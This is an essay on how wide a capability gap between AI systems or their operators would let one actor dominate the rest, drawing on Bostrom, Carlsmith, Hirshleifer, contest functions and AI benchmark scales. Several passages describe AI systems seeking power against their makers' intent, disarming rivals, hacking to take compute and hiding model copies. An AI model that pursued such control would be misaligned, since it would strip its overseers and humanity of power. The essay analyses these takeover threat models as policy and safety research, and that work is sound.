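# How large a capability gap between AI systems would end a balance of power

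## The question and its background

Suppose that different companies and governments run ten advanced AI systems, and one is better than the rest. If it is only a little better, the other nine can presumably stop it from taking control by defending themselves or joining forces, but if the gap is wide enough, they cannot. There is no accepted figure for how wide the gap must be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, lists "What intelligence level is needed for this strategic advantage?" as an open question.

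Capability here means how well a system achieves goals across many tasks. The leader is the most capable system, or the company or state that runs it, and the followers are its less capable rivals. Most of the reasoning about a state that controls its AI system also applies to a system that is no longer under anyone's control, because both face much the same opposition from everyone else.

### Two meanings of "unipolar"

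The balance of power is an old idea from the study of relations between states. A balance holds when no actor can subdue the others, because its rivals can stop it, alone or together. A state that is stronger than each of its neighbours can still lose to all of them combined.

Political scientists classify international systems by the number of dominant powers, or poles. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Are We Still Counting Tanks?* traces the first formulations of this idea to Harold Lasswell (1948) and Morton Kaplan (1957), and the most influential one to Kenneth Waltz (1979), who borrowed from economics. Waltz's world can have one pole (unipolar), two (bipolar) or several (multipolar), just as a market can have one seller, two or a few. According to a Hoover Institution essay, roughly equal powers in a multipolar system form alliances to pursue their own ambitions and check those of their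 rivals.

People who write about AI borrowed these words and gave "unipolar" a much stronger meaning. For a political scientist, a unipolar world has a single superpower with almost unmatched military strength. Many would say the United States held that position in the 1990s, though it could not dictate to Russia or China. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the word for a future that a single superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) shapes more or less alone. So in the AI debate, a unipolar outcome means that one actor gains lasting control over all others, and a multipolar outcome means that several actors keep enough power to resist one another. A lead that would make a state the sole superpower in Waltz's sense could be far too small to give it that kind of control.

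### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end state a singleton, which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth.

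A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom also gives an example with no ruler, a moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted it and can tell who complies, everyone else does better by joining, so the code spreads to everyone. If it prescribes enough, it coordinates behaviour across the whole world, and Bostrom counts that as a singleton. Even a superintelligent machine might control only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. We could therefore know that the future will be unipolar and still know rather little about what living in it would be like.

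Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage", defined as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Whether a lead is sufficient depends on what others have, so no fixed level of capability can be the threshold. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

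Bostrom's standard, an advantage large enough to dominate the world, is also very high, and a leader or a follower could do enormous damage without meeting it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, introduces a lower standard, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala points out that an AI system might turn on its makers without aiming to rule the world, for instance to gain room to act and to fend off more powerful AI systems. A balance of power in Bostrom's sense, where nobody is able to dominate, could hold even while hundreds of millions of people died.

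### Having the advantage and using it

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes two ways the United States might have made this monopoly permanent. It could have built up its arsenal and then threatened, or carried out, a first strike on the Soviet Union, or it could have used the monopoly to bring about a world government. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell's position, as Perkins (1994) reconstructs it, was conditional, because he hoped the threat of war would make the Soviets accept world government or international control of atomic energy.

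Neither thing happened. Washington tried a mild version of the political route in 1946 with the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would have taken over nuclear weapons and no great power could have vetoed penalties for cheating. Stalin saw that the Western side could outvote him, and the plan collapsed. Dwight Eisenhower, president from 1953, recoiled from the expected death toll of a strike. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes him as saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

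The American lead may never have been decisive. The arsenal was small at first. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter objected that losing a few cities would hardly have crippled the Soviet Union, since it had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Even so, the episode shows that a state can hold a weapon nobody else has, expect the monopoly to end soon, and still not use it to rule.

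In Dialogue Review's summary, Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that an AI system would show the same restraint. It might stake everything it has on a chance of gaining more, which states rarely do. A single coherent system also need not fear internal splits, as human movements do. And a technology that could disarm every rival without killing anyone would remove the moral and political objections that weighed on the Americans. The first two reasons apply much less to a company or government that has such a system than to a system that acts for itself, because people with the usual fears and factions still make the decisions there. But the ability to disarm rivals without killing anyone would tempt both. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, imagines a "bloodless regime change" and thinks that whoever gets superintelligence first would have a strong incentive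 to use it.

Pimpale instead wants to include willingness in the definition, so that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. A plague that spared a chosen few would then count as an advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. This definition is sensible for judging threats, but Bostrom's narrower version is easier to use when asking how large a gap must be, because two leaders with the same lead can differ in what they are prepared to do.

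### From Good to Aschenbrenner

The worry that a lead might keep growing is older than any of these terms. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) expected that once such a machine existed, ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good was comparing machines with people, which leaves open how the first machine would fare against a second, slightly worse one.

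Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, argued from about 2001 that a self-improving system could pull far ahead in days or even hours. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this with him at length. In a 2005 note, Bostrom argued that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to prevent rivals from catching up. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind, largely because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. That trend is fairly weak evidence, since the last step, from a few large units to one, has not yet happened.

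Soon after the 2014 book came out, readers used numbers to test the idea of world domination. Grace's group discussed a project with a budget of a billion dollars. The AI researcher Paul Christiano remarked that if the project became 10,000 times more productive, it would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought this was the wrong comparison, because a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can overpower the armies that matter, or steal faster than the world grows. Christiano replied that a firm that dominant would more likely have its assets confiscated than get away with theft. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless change was very rapid. But if AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might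 end up with 90%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked the question about states instead of AI systems. *Situational Awareness* (2024) considers the United States and China, and uses the Gulf War of 1991 to judge how large a lead would be decisive. The American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology over an Iraqi army of about the same size. It won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 coalition dead and an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's. His own estimate is close to this. He claims that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be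 decisive."

The conclusion depends on the rate of compression, which is a guess. The analogy is also weak because the coalition's victory fell far short of world domination. The coalition beat one state without nuclear weapons, drove it out of Kuwait and left its government in place. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrents too. If he is right, the change would be different in kind from a lost war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes it as a move from anarchy, in which states have no authority above them, to hierarchy.

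### Where people disagree

Some hold that small leads become decisive, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI systems do most AI research, each advance speeds up the next and the gap can only grow. Whoever reached that point first, even narrowly, would become impossible to catch and could easily neutralise everyone else's defences.

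Others expect rivals to stay close enough to check the leader. Pimpale argues that because present-day systems need lengthy training, going from human level to strongly superhuman would take months or years, with several projects advancing at the same time and secrets leaking between them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had said in a 2007 talk that people would probably be too slow to monitor AI systems, "but AIs could monitor AIs."

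A third view is that AI is a very useful but ordinary technology that spreads through the economy and takes over tasks people now do. Amadori and colleagues call this the replacement doctrine. Its adherents disagree about how many jobs will disappear, but they do not expect AI to produce military technology that would let one actor prevail over all others.

The last two views both predict that a balance survives, but for different reasons. People who expect close rivals can accept that a ten-year lead would be decisive; they doubt only that anyone will get one. People who hold the replacement doctrine, which treats AI as an ordinary technology, doubt that even ten years would be enough. Data on how fast followers catch up could in principle settle the disagreement between supporters of the dominance doctrine and those who expect close rivals, but whether the replacement doctrine is right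 depends on what a lead would let its holder do.

(Amadori and colleagues' remaining doctrine, extinction, agrees with the dominance doctrine about the speed and denies that anyone will keep control of the winning system. The leader is then the AI system itself, and its operators lose along with everyone else.)

### Why the answer matters

Governments are likely to act on their beliefs about the threshold, right or wrong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, and the size of the winner's advantage helps determine whether they race or pause. In some cases both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will use the pause to get ahead. A state that thinks a few months' lead is decisive has strong reason to fear this, and perhaps to attack a rival's project before it matures.

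It also matters for people's safety, though here people also disagree about which outcome to hope for. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for multipolarity with a thought experiment. Suppose each new AI system has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may be able to bargain for a place in a coalition, as small states do. With the ten systems of the opening example, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 percent.

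That figure assumes that the ten systems are independent draws. If their makers all use similar training methods, all ten could share a flaw, and ten would be little better than one. The argument also depends on the aligned minority surviving among the rest, which it will do only if the capability gaps stay small enough.

The argument against a balance of power is that several superintelligences might fight a long war in which people could die as bystanders, even if many of the systems were benevolent. Bostrom makes a related case for a good singleton, a single agency at the top that could prevent arms races and other coordination failures that independent powers may be unable to solve among themselves. But he adds that if the singleton turns out to be bad, no outside power remains to invade it, outcompete it or take in its refugees. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favor a multipolar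 outcome, but concede that if persistent conflict is likely enough, humanity might be safer relying entirely on one system.

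## What a capability gap is and how to state it

The size of the best AI system's lead in a group of ten depends on whether we compare it with the average system, the runner-up, or the other nine combined. The same ten systems can look balanced on one comparison and lopsided on another. A large lead over the average doesn't establish dominance, because in a large enough population a system can be fifty times as capable as the average and still have an exact equal.

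### Average, runner-up and everyone else

Suppose for the moment that capability is a quantity like weight, so that one system can have twice as much of it as another and the amounts of several systems add up. There are N systems with a mean capability of m, and the leader has r times the mean. The mean includes the leader. The total is then N × m, so

leader's share of the total = (r × m) / (N × m) = r / N.

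The leader exceeds all the others combined when its share is more than half, which means that r must be above N/2.

With ten systems, r must be above 5. If the other nine are equally capable, they split the remaining half, so a leader at five times the average is nine times as capable as each rival. The two figures differ because the average includes the leader. With 1,000 systems, the leader must have more than 500 times the average, or 999 times each of the others if they are equally capable. A leader at six times the average holds 60 percent of the total among ten systems but 0.6 percent among a thousand, so a ratio to the average means little until we know how many systems there are.

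Even together, r and N don't specify how capability is divided among the other systems, which affects how many of them must combine to outweigh the leader. Suppose there are ten systems and the leader has four times the average capability, or 40 percent of the total. If the other nine are equal, it takes seven of them to outweigh the leader, since six only match it. But if the runner-up has 3.9 times the average and the other eight share the rest equally, the runner-up needs just one ally.

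Weak systems also distort the average. If there are two equally capable systems and 98 others that can do almost nothing, each of the two is about 50 times as capable as the average, even though neither is ahead of the other.

### When capabilities do not add up

The threshold of N/2 depends on addition, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science argued for seven years over whether anyone could measure human sensation. One member held that laws about the intensity of sensations were meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add two of them. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) answered that ratios do not require addition. He claimed that one could make a set of standard weights with three suitable balances, without putting two weights in the same pan.

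One liquid can be twice as dense as another, but pouring two equally dense liquids together does not double the density. AI capability could be similar. It might make sense to call one system "twice as capable" as another even if two equal systems working together were not twice as capable as one.

How much more capable a group is than an individual depends on the task. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that organisations are much more capable than individuals at some tasks, especially those they can split into parts and do in parallel. Searching a large body of software for flaws is probably such a task, but chess is not. The best chess engines would never lose to a human player even over thousands of games, and a thousand players voting on each move would probably do no better. Some groups, though, achieve more than their members could separately. Carlsmith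 warns that an AI system could outperform the best individual workers by a wide margin and still not outperform the best human collectives with the best technology.

A simple formula covers these cases. Let n followers, each of strength f, have a combined strength of n^a × f, where the exponent a describes how well they combine. If a is 1, their strengths add, and a leader must be more than nine times as strong as each of nine followers to exceed their combined strength. If a is 0, the group is no stronger than one member, so a leader stronger than any one follower is stronger than the whole group. If a is 0.5, the leader must be more than three times as strong as each of nine followers, or about 32 times as strong as each of 999. If a is 1.2, the group is stronger than the sum of its members, and the leader must be about 14 times as strong as each of nine followers.

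So it matters a great deal whether a struggle between AI systems would be more like searching software or more like chess. In the first case the leader has to worry about all its rivals combined, in the second mainly about the runner-up. (Whether the followers would join forces at all is another matter.)

### Where "twice as capable" has a meaning

Stevens also sorted scales by what one may do with their numbers. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, gives only an order. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a matter of convenience. For example, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so "twice as long" means the same thing in any unit. Calendar dates form an interval scale, while durations form a ratio scale.

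The usual measures of AI capability fall into different classes.

| Unit | What "twice as much" means | Do the amounts of several rivals add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score (share of a fixed set of tasks that a system solves) | Twice as many of those tasks | No, they may all solve the same ones |
| Elo rating (a score from wins and losses, as in chess) | Nothing; only differences count | No |
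| Task time horizon (how long a task takes people, for tasks the system completes half the time) | Tasks that take people twice as long | No, two one-hour systems do not make a two-hour system |
| Compute (computing power) | Twice as many calculations per second | Yes, if the rivals can share the work |
| Income | Twice as much money | Yes |
| Lead time | The follower needs twice as long to catch up | No |

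Only compute and income fit the r/N calculation directly, and neither is capability itself. Compute is an input to capability, and income is partly a result of it.

A benchmark score is the share of tasks a model completes, so the ratio of two scores is not the ratio of two capabilities. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a pupil with six answers right out of ten is not 50 percent better at maths than one with four. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes the same point about FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points could mean that a model has become much better at mathematics, or that it has learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. If one model solves more of the easier problems and another more of the hardest, their scores alone do not show which is better at mathematics.

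Elo ratings work better for games, because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. The odds of winning also form a true ratio scale. But as Lewis argues, a model that beats another 999 times out of 1,000 in coding contests is not a thousand times better at coding. The odds of winning would be an excellent unit for a balance of power, since a conflict between AI systems is also a contest. However, the ratings would have to come from that kind of contest, not from chess or coding.

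The most ambitious attempt at a single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong from weak models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The zero is therefore arbitrary.

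Moving the zero of the scale can change ratios a lot. In the index's original units, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65, which would make GPT-5 46 percent more capable. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that the same two models score 130 and 150, a difference of 15 percent. Suppose one system at GPT-5's level faces nine at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The leader's share of total capability, r/N, is 14 percent in the old units and 11 percent in the new ones. It would be 90 percent if we moved the zero of the old scale up to 1.80, which the formula allows. These shares are meaningless because the choice of zero is arbitrary.

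Differences on the index are more meaningful, though people dispute how much more. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that this holds only if the S-curve has the same shape for every benchmark, and that otherwise the index shows only the order of the models. That order seems fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) used a separate collection of test results and ranked 74 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement).

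Time horizons have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful. Ho and colleagues found that differences on their scale correspond roughly to ratios of time horizon, with horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58) for a model that scores C. The gap of 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 therefore means a horizon about 22 times as long. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, one doubling for every five points, gives a ratio of 16. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap is also a lead of about a year and a half. The gap between the same two models can therefore be stated as 15 percent, 46 percent, 16 times or 18 months.

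A system with twice the time horizon is probably not twice as capable in any sense that matters here. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. He suspects that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so a tenfold difference in time may reflect a modest difference in ability. METR, which devised the measure, also cautions in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and each takes people longer to fix.

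The estimates are also rough. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from under two hours to over twenty. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable ways of fitting the data lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. A measured horizon 30 percent longer than another system's is therefore weak evidence of any capability gap.

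Lewis thinks that money may be the least bad measure, because it is clear why anyone should care about it. But it can make a small gap in capability look huge. Careers at the top of football can differ by orders of magnitude in earnings and championships, although even Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times as fast or kick ten times as hard as an ordinary professional. The winners take most of the prizes even if they are only slightly better. If competition between AI companies works like this, a company with a small lead in capability could earn most of the income, and could then spend it on widening the lead.

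### Who counts as a member

The r/N calculation also depends on what N counts, and there are several options. Counting models is the easiest and probably the worst. The list that Ho and colleagues published includes GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, all from OpenAI. A company's older models lower the average, but they are not rivals that could stop its newest one.

A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Copies that work towards the same goals should count as one member, with their number included in that member's strength. Carlsmith suggests that copies of one system may coordinate and share information much more effectively than human groups do. Counting each copy as a member would make N enormous, and no single copy would stand out. Copies of the same model that serve two hostile governments should count as two members.

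An actor's strength depends on how good its model is and how many copies it can run, which is limited mostly by its compute. If we multiply the two, a follower whose model is a third as good but who runs four times as many copies is stronger than the leader. A follower who steals the leader's model closes the gap in model quality but not the gap in compute. Multiplying assumes that the copies' work adds up, but a million copies of the worse model may be useless on a problem that only the better one can solve.

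The size of the gap can also depend on whether we compare companies or states. Suppose five companies have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the world's AI compute. No company has more than the others combined. But if the first three are in one country and its government can take charge of them in a crisis, that government controls 75 percent. Companies are the right units to compare for a question about market power, and states are usually the right ones for a question about war.

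The most important choice in stating a capability gap is whether to include people. Carlsmith argues that many AI systems with similar capabilities could compete and cooperate without people, balancing one another while humans as a group lose power. He compares this with the position of chimpanzees, who are not helped by the fact that no single person or institution rules the world. For example, ten AI systems might each have 9.9 percent of total capability and humanity the remaining 1 percent. There would be no gap between the leading systems, and the outcome would be multipolar by the usual definition.

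Carlsmith calls the human position in such a world "tenuous" if basically all of the most capable systems seek power in ways their makers did not intend and those systems drive most scientific and economic growth. He also concedes that the chimpanzee analogy is far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so a large gap in intelligence does not always bring control. People can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. Still, a balance among AI systems would protect people only if some of those systems were willing to include them in a coalition, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope.

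### A system that is far ahead in one field

The discussion so far assumes that each system has a single level of capability. For present AI systems this is a tolerable simplification, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general level predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

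In an extreme case, ten systems compete in ten fields, one of which is hacking. Nine of the systems have a capability of 5 in every field, and the tenth has 50 in hacking and 1 in everything else. The tenth averages 5.9 across the fields against 5 for each rival, which looks like near parity. But in hacking it exceeds the other nine's combined 45, and in every other field it has a fifth of any rival's capability.

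An overall index could hide such a system. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable within their domain. An index also depends on its weights, and there is no neutral way to set them. Lewis notes that models that are strong at coding will rise if the people who run an index add several difficult coding benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that it is inconsistent to describe models as uneven and then explain them by one to three underlying capabilities. It favours a profile with a separate level for each of a moderate number of abilities defined in advance.

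A profile would show the specialist's lead in hacking, but someone would still have to judge how much that lead matters. Carlsmith does not require a dangerous system to outperform people in every strategically relevant field, and he lists hacking as a way to get money, information and compute. He adds that its importance depends on how well the attacks work against the defences of the time. The specialist may come to lead in most fields if it can steal enough compute to catch up in research, but it is the weakest of the ten if its rivals can keep their important machines out of reach.

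## From a gap to a chance of winning

If one side in a conflict is twice as strong as the other, it will probably win, but its chance could be anywhere from slightly better than even to nearly certain. A much better poker player often loses a single hand, while a much better chess player rarely loses a game. Economists describe how much strength affects the outcome with a contest function, a formula that turns the strengths of two sides into each side's chance of winning.

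### The same gap can be minor or overwhelming

The most common contest function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. Let R be the stronger side's strength divided by the weaker side's. The stronger side's chance of winning is

p = R^m / (R^m + 1),

where the exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. In other words, the odds are R^m to 1. Two equal sides always have even chances. If one is twice as strong, its odds are 1.4 to 1 when m is 0.5, 2 to 1 when m is 1, and 16 to 1 when m is 4.

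| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning when twice as strong | Lead needed for a 90% chance | Lead needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 81 times | 9,801 times |
| 1 | 67% | 9 times | 99 times |
| 4 | 94% | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |

A leader that wants to be 99 percent sure of winning needs about three times its rival's strength in one kind of contest and nearly ten thousand times in another. So two people who agree on the size of the lead could still disagree about whether the leader could win.

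The economist Jack Hirshleifer extended Tullock's approach to wars, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), he notes that p can also mean either a side's chance of winning the whole prize or the share of the prize it gets. A 94 percent chance of ruling the world is very different from a guaranteed 94 percent of its resources. If the resources are shared, the rival survives with 6 percent, which may be enough to retaliate or rebuild.

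Tullock's formula also covers more than two sides. Each side's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power m, divided by the sum of all sides' strengths, each raised to m. Suppose ten AI systems fight a free-for-all and the leader is twice as strong as each of nine equal followers. The leader wins 14 percent of the time when m is 0.5, 18 percent when m is 1, and 64 percent when m is 4. But if the nine followers combine and their strengths add up, the leader's chance at m = 4 falls to about 0.2 percent, because high decisiveness helps the stronger side, which is now the coalition.

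### Elo ratings

Chess players have used a contest function for decades. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which a player who is d points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or 91 percent. A lead of 800 points means odds of 100 to 1.

This is Tullock's formula in different units. If we define a player's strength as 10^(rating/400), a 400-point lead means ten times the strength, and the odds equal the ratio of strengths, so m is 1. But we could also define strength as 10^(rating/800). The same lead would then mean only 3.2 times the strength, m would be 2, and every prediction would stay the same. So we can't tell from wins and losses how decisive a contest is unless we also have a measure of strength that doesn't come from the results.

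For a chess program, computing power could be that measure. Someone could have a program play many games against a copy of itself with twice as much computing power. If the copy came out 60 Elo points ahead, its odds would be about 1.4 to 1, and the decisiveness of computing power in chess would be 0.5. If the lead were 120 points, the decisiveness would be 1, and if it were 240 points, the decisiveness would be 2. The same method would work for any contest between AI systems that someone can stage many times.

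### Ratios and differences

Hirshleifer was not satisfied with Tullock's formula, partly because it implies that a side that commits nothing loses everything, even if the enemy commits only a single soldier. In reality, a nation that surrenders usually keeps something, because finding and extracting all the spoils takes effort.

The other problem is where extra strength helps most. Hirshleifer argues that in war it helps most around equality, when a force goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. Ewerhart, an economist who works on military conflict, likewise reports that in accounts of military practice, extra troops bring increasing returns until a side matches the enemy and diminishing returns after that. In Tullock's formula, returns always start to diminish too early, before the sides are equal. At m = 4 this happens when a side has 88 percent of the enemy's strength,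 and at m = 1 or below returns diminish from the start. Trevor Dupuy's curves for battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which Hirshleifer cites, generally turn close to equality. Dupuy attributed the small difference to the greater effectiveness of German units.

Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between the two sides' commitments, C1 and C2:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (C1 − C2))),

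where k plays the role of decisiveness. This has the same shape as Elo's formula, with military forces in place of ratings.

The choice between the formulas matters a lot if AI systems keep improving. Suppose the leader has a strength of 2, the follower has a strength of 1, and k is 0.04. Under Hirshleifer's formula, the leader's chance of winning is 51 percent. If both become a hundred times as strong, the leader is still twice as strong as the follower, so its chance is unchanged under Tullock's formula. Under Hirshleifer's, it rises to 98 percent. A balance could therefore fail even if the ratio between the two sides stayed constant.

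Hirshleifer suggests that the ratio form suits idealised battles, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits conflicts in which the loser has refuges, information is imperfect and the victor gets tired or distracted. AI systems probably wouldn't get tired, but they could have refuges, since a follower can hide a copy of its model on a disk in a safe.

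In Hirshleifer's formula, one side can also give up. He works through a case in which two sides fight equally well but one values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. With k at 0.04, the first side does best to spend about 66 on the contest, and the second to spend nothing. The first ends up with 93 percent of the prize and the second with 7 percent. If both value it at 100, neither spends anything and they share it equally. The capability gap is zero in both cases, so the lopsided result in the first comes entirely from how much each side wants to win. An AI system that cared only about control could end up with most of it against equally capable rivals that also cared about other things.

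### When rivals can coexist

These formulas describe a single contest between sides whose resources don't depend on earlier contests. But a side that wins territory or computers can use them in the next fight, so a small advantage might grow until the other side is eliminated. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asks when rivals can continue to coexist under these conditions.

Anarchy, the lack of any authority above the participants, need not be chaotic. The book version of *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2009) gives as examples gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and elephant seals fighting over females. Each participant divides its resources between production and fighting. Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above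 the minimum they need to survive.

A simple version of the model shows why decisiveness matters. Two sides put the same share of their resources into fighting, and the contest function determines how they divide all resources the following year. One side starts with twice as much as the other. If m is 0.5, its advantage shrinks from 2 to 1.41 in the first year, then 1.19 and 1.09, and the two sides end up equal. If m is 2, its advantage grows from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256, and soon the other side has practically nothing. If m is exactly 1, the advantage stays at 2.

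When decisiveness is below 1, a side with twice the forces gets less than twice the spoils, so the richer side cannot hold on to everything it has. Above 1, it gets more than twice the spoils and can use the extra to build more forces. Putting all resources at stake every year is unrealistic, but if only a tenth were at stake each year, the same thing would happen more slowly. A side would survive even at high decisiveness if it had something the other could never take.

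Low decisiveness doesn't guarantee an equal balance. Suppose the leader gets q times as much fighting strength as the follower from each unit of resources, perhaps because its AI system is better. If m is below 1, the division of resources settles at q^(m/(1−m)) to 1. If the leader's resources are twice as effective, the ratio is 2 to 1 at m = 0.5, 8 to 1 at m = 0.75 and 512 to 1 at m = 0.9. The follower survives in all three cases, but 1/513 of the world's resources may not be enough to run a country or a company.

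Suppose there are 100 units of resources and the follower's minimum income is ten, below which it collapses. If m is 0.5, the leader can be up to 9 times as effective as the follower before the follower collapses. That limit falls to 2.1 times if m is 0.75 and 1.3 times if m is 0.9. The minimum of ten is invented, but for any minimum, the largest gap that a balance can survive shrinks quickly as m approaches 1.

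The weaker side can partly compensate by fighting harder. Since it has less, it gains proportionally more from an extra unit of fighting. When the leader is twice as effective, m is 0.75, and each side chooses the share of fighting that leaves it the most to live on, the leader spends 46 percent of its resources on fighting and the follower 68 percent. The follower then holds 29 of the 100 units instead of 11, but after what it uses for fighting, it has only about 9 left to live on, so it still collapses if it needs 10.

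Even equals can ruin each other in this way. Two equal sides each spend m/(2 − m) of their resources on fighting, which is a third at m = 0.5 and 82 percent at m = 0.9. If each side starts with 50 units, it has 33 left to live on in the first case and 9 in the second. The share rises with more participants, so ten equal sides spend 47 percent each at m = 0.5, where two would spend 33 percent. A balance can therefore break down with no capability gap if fighting is decisive enough to force everyone into a ruinous arms race.

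A balance can also break down without producing a single ruler. Hirshleifer says that anarchy can dissolve into hierarchy or into "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live like this because their food moves around too much to be worth guarding. Data centres and chip factories stay in one place, so hierarchy seems much more likely for AI systems.

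The result also depends on each side acting as a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, instead models each side as a group whose members decide individually how much to fight. Members are tempted to let others do the fighting, since everyone in the group shares the gains. Hausken finds that fighting and production can then coexist even when m is above 1, although the equilibrium becomes easier to upset as m rises. A company or a state is at least partly a group of this kind. A thousand copies of one AI system with the same goal may not be tempted to leave the fighting to each other, so Hirshleifer's original, less stable model may fit them better. If so, replacing human organisations with well-coordinated AI systems could end a balance even if nobody's relative strength changed.

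### Lanchester's laws

Hirshleifer's models take strength as given. To compare a few good fighters with many worse ones, we need a rule for combining quality and numbers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two such rules during the First World War.

The linear law applies when fighters can only fight one-on-one, as in a narrow pass, so that extra fighters have to wait. A side's strength is then the quality of its fighters multiplied by their number.

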